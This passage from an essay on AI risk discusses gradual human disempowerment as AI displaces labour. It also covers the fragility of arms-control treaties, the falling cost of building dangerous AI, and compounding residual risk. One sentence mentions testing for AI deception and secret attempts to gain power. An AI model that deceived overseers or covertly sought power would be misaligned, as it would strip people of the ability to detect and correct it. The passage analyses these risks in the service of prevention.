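More time would not help if people failed to notice what was happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops the danger Shah mentioned, a permanent loss of control through many small steps. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and both have to offer something in return. If AI takes over more of this work, employers and governments will need people less and have less reason to look after them.

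Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result. A government that does not depend on taxing its citizens' work can more easily ignore them, and many do. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area lead to losses in another. For example, companies that make their money from AI can lobby for rules that let them replace more people, who then have less power to object.

A gradual loss of influence could fail to trigger the sort of response Pichai expects. If people lose 3% of their remaining influence over society every year, but protest only when they lose at least 5% in a single year, they never protest. After 23 years they have lost half their influence, and after 50 years they have 22% left, which may be too little to change course even if everybody then agrees that something has gone wrong. A sudden loss of 10% in the first year would have provoked a reaction while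 they still had most of their influence. These numbers are invented, but a slower danger can be worse if people respond to sudden losses rather than to the total lost.

Voters would notice mass unemployment long before they lost the vote, and politicians might compete to protect them, so there would probably be some response. But the easiest response would be to pay people an income, which would replace their wages but not the bargaining power that came with their work. If AI also raised living standards, many people might be content with this arrangement until a later government or company decided to pay them less.

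The sceptical forecasters took slow harms of this general kind fairly seriously. They gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large drop in wellbeing by 2100, twice the concerned group's 2%, although they thought extinction far less likely.

More time therefore reduces the risk only if people can see the danger growing. Detecting a sudden takeover in advance requires tests for deception and secret attempts to gain power. Detecting a gradual one requires measuring influence directly, and Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring how far AI is displacing people in the economy, culture and politics. A government could publish these figures every year, as it does for inflation, and decide in advance which levels would require action. The figures would be public, although people would be less alarmed by them than by a sudden disaster.

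### Making a response last

A response also has to survive changes of government, and the history of arms control suggests it may not. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, and the United States left it in 2002. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year is more likely than not to collapse within 35 years. The Montreal Protocol has lasted longer, but countries had less reason to break it as substitutes for CFCs improved.

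For AI, the temptation would probably grow as better chips and algorithms made a dangerous system cheaper to build. If such a system costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $1 million in ten years. More companies, governments and criminal groups could then afford one. If each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of secretly building one, the yearly risk that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten of them and 63% with a thousand. Restrictions on research, like those in the draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, would slow the fall in cost.

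The residual risk of 0.2% a year in the earlier calculation is therefore unlikely to stay constant. With a constant residual risk and a response after five years, the total risk over the century was 25%. If the residual risk instead grows by 3% a year, it passes the original 2% after 78 years, and the century's total rises to 68%. If it shrinks by 3% a year, the century's total is about 15%. The total is still about 15% after a thousand years, because each century adds much less risk than the one before. With a constant 0.2%, the thousand-year total was 88%.

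An agreement that holds dangerous AI back produces that decline only if people use the time to learn how to control more capable systems, and to protect computer networks and public health against any dangerous AI that someone eventually builds in secret. A 20-year ban could be enough if researchers found a reliable method of control in the fifteenth year and governments made sure that everyone used it. If researchers found no such method, the ban would end with the problem unsolved and many more people able to afford to build dangerous AI.
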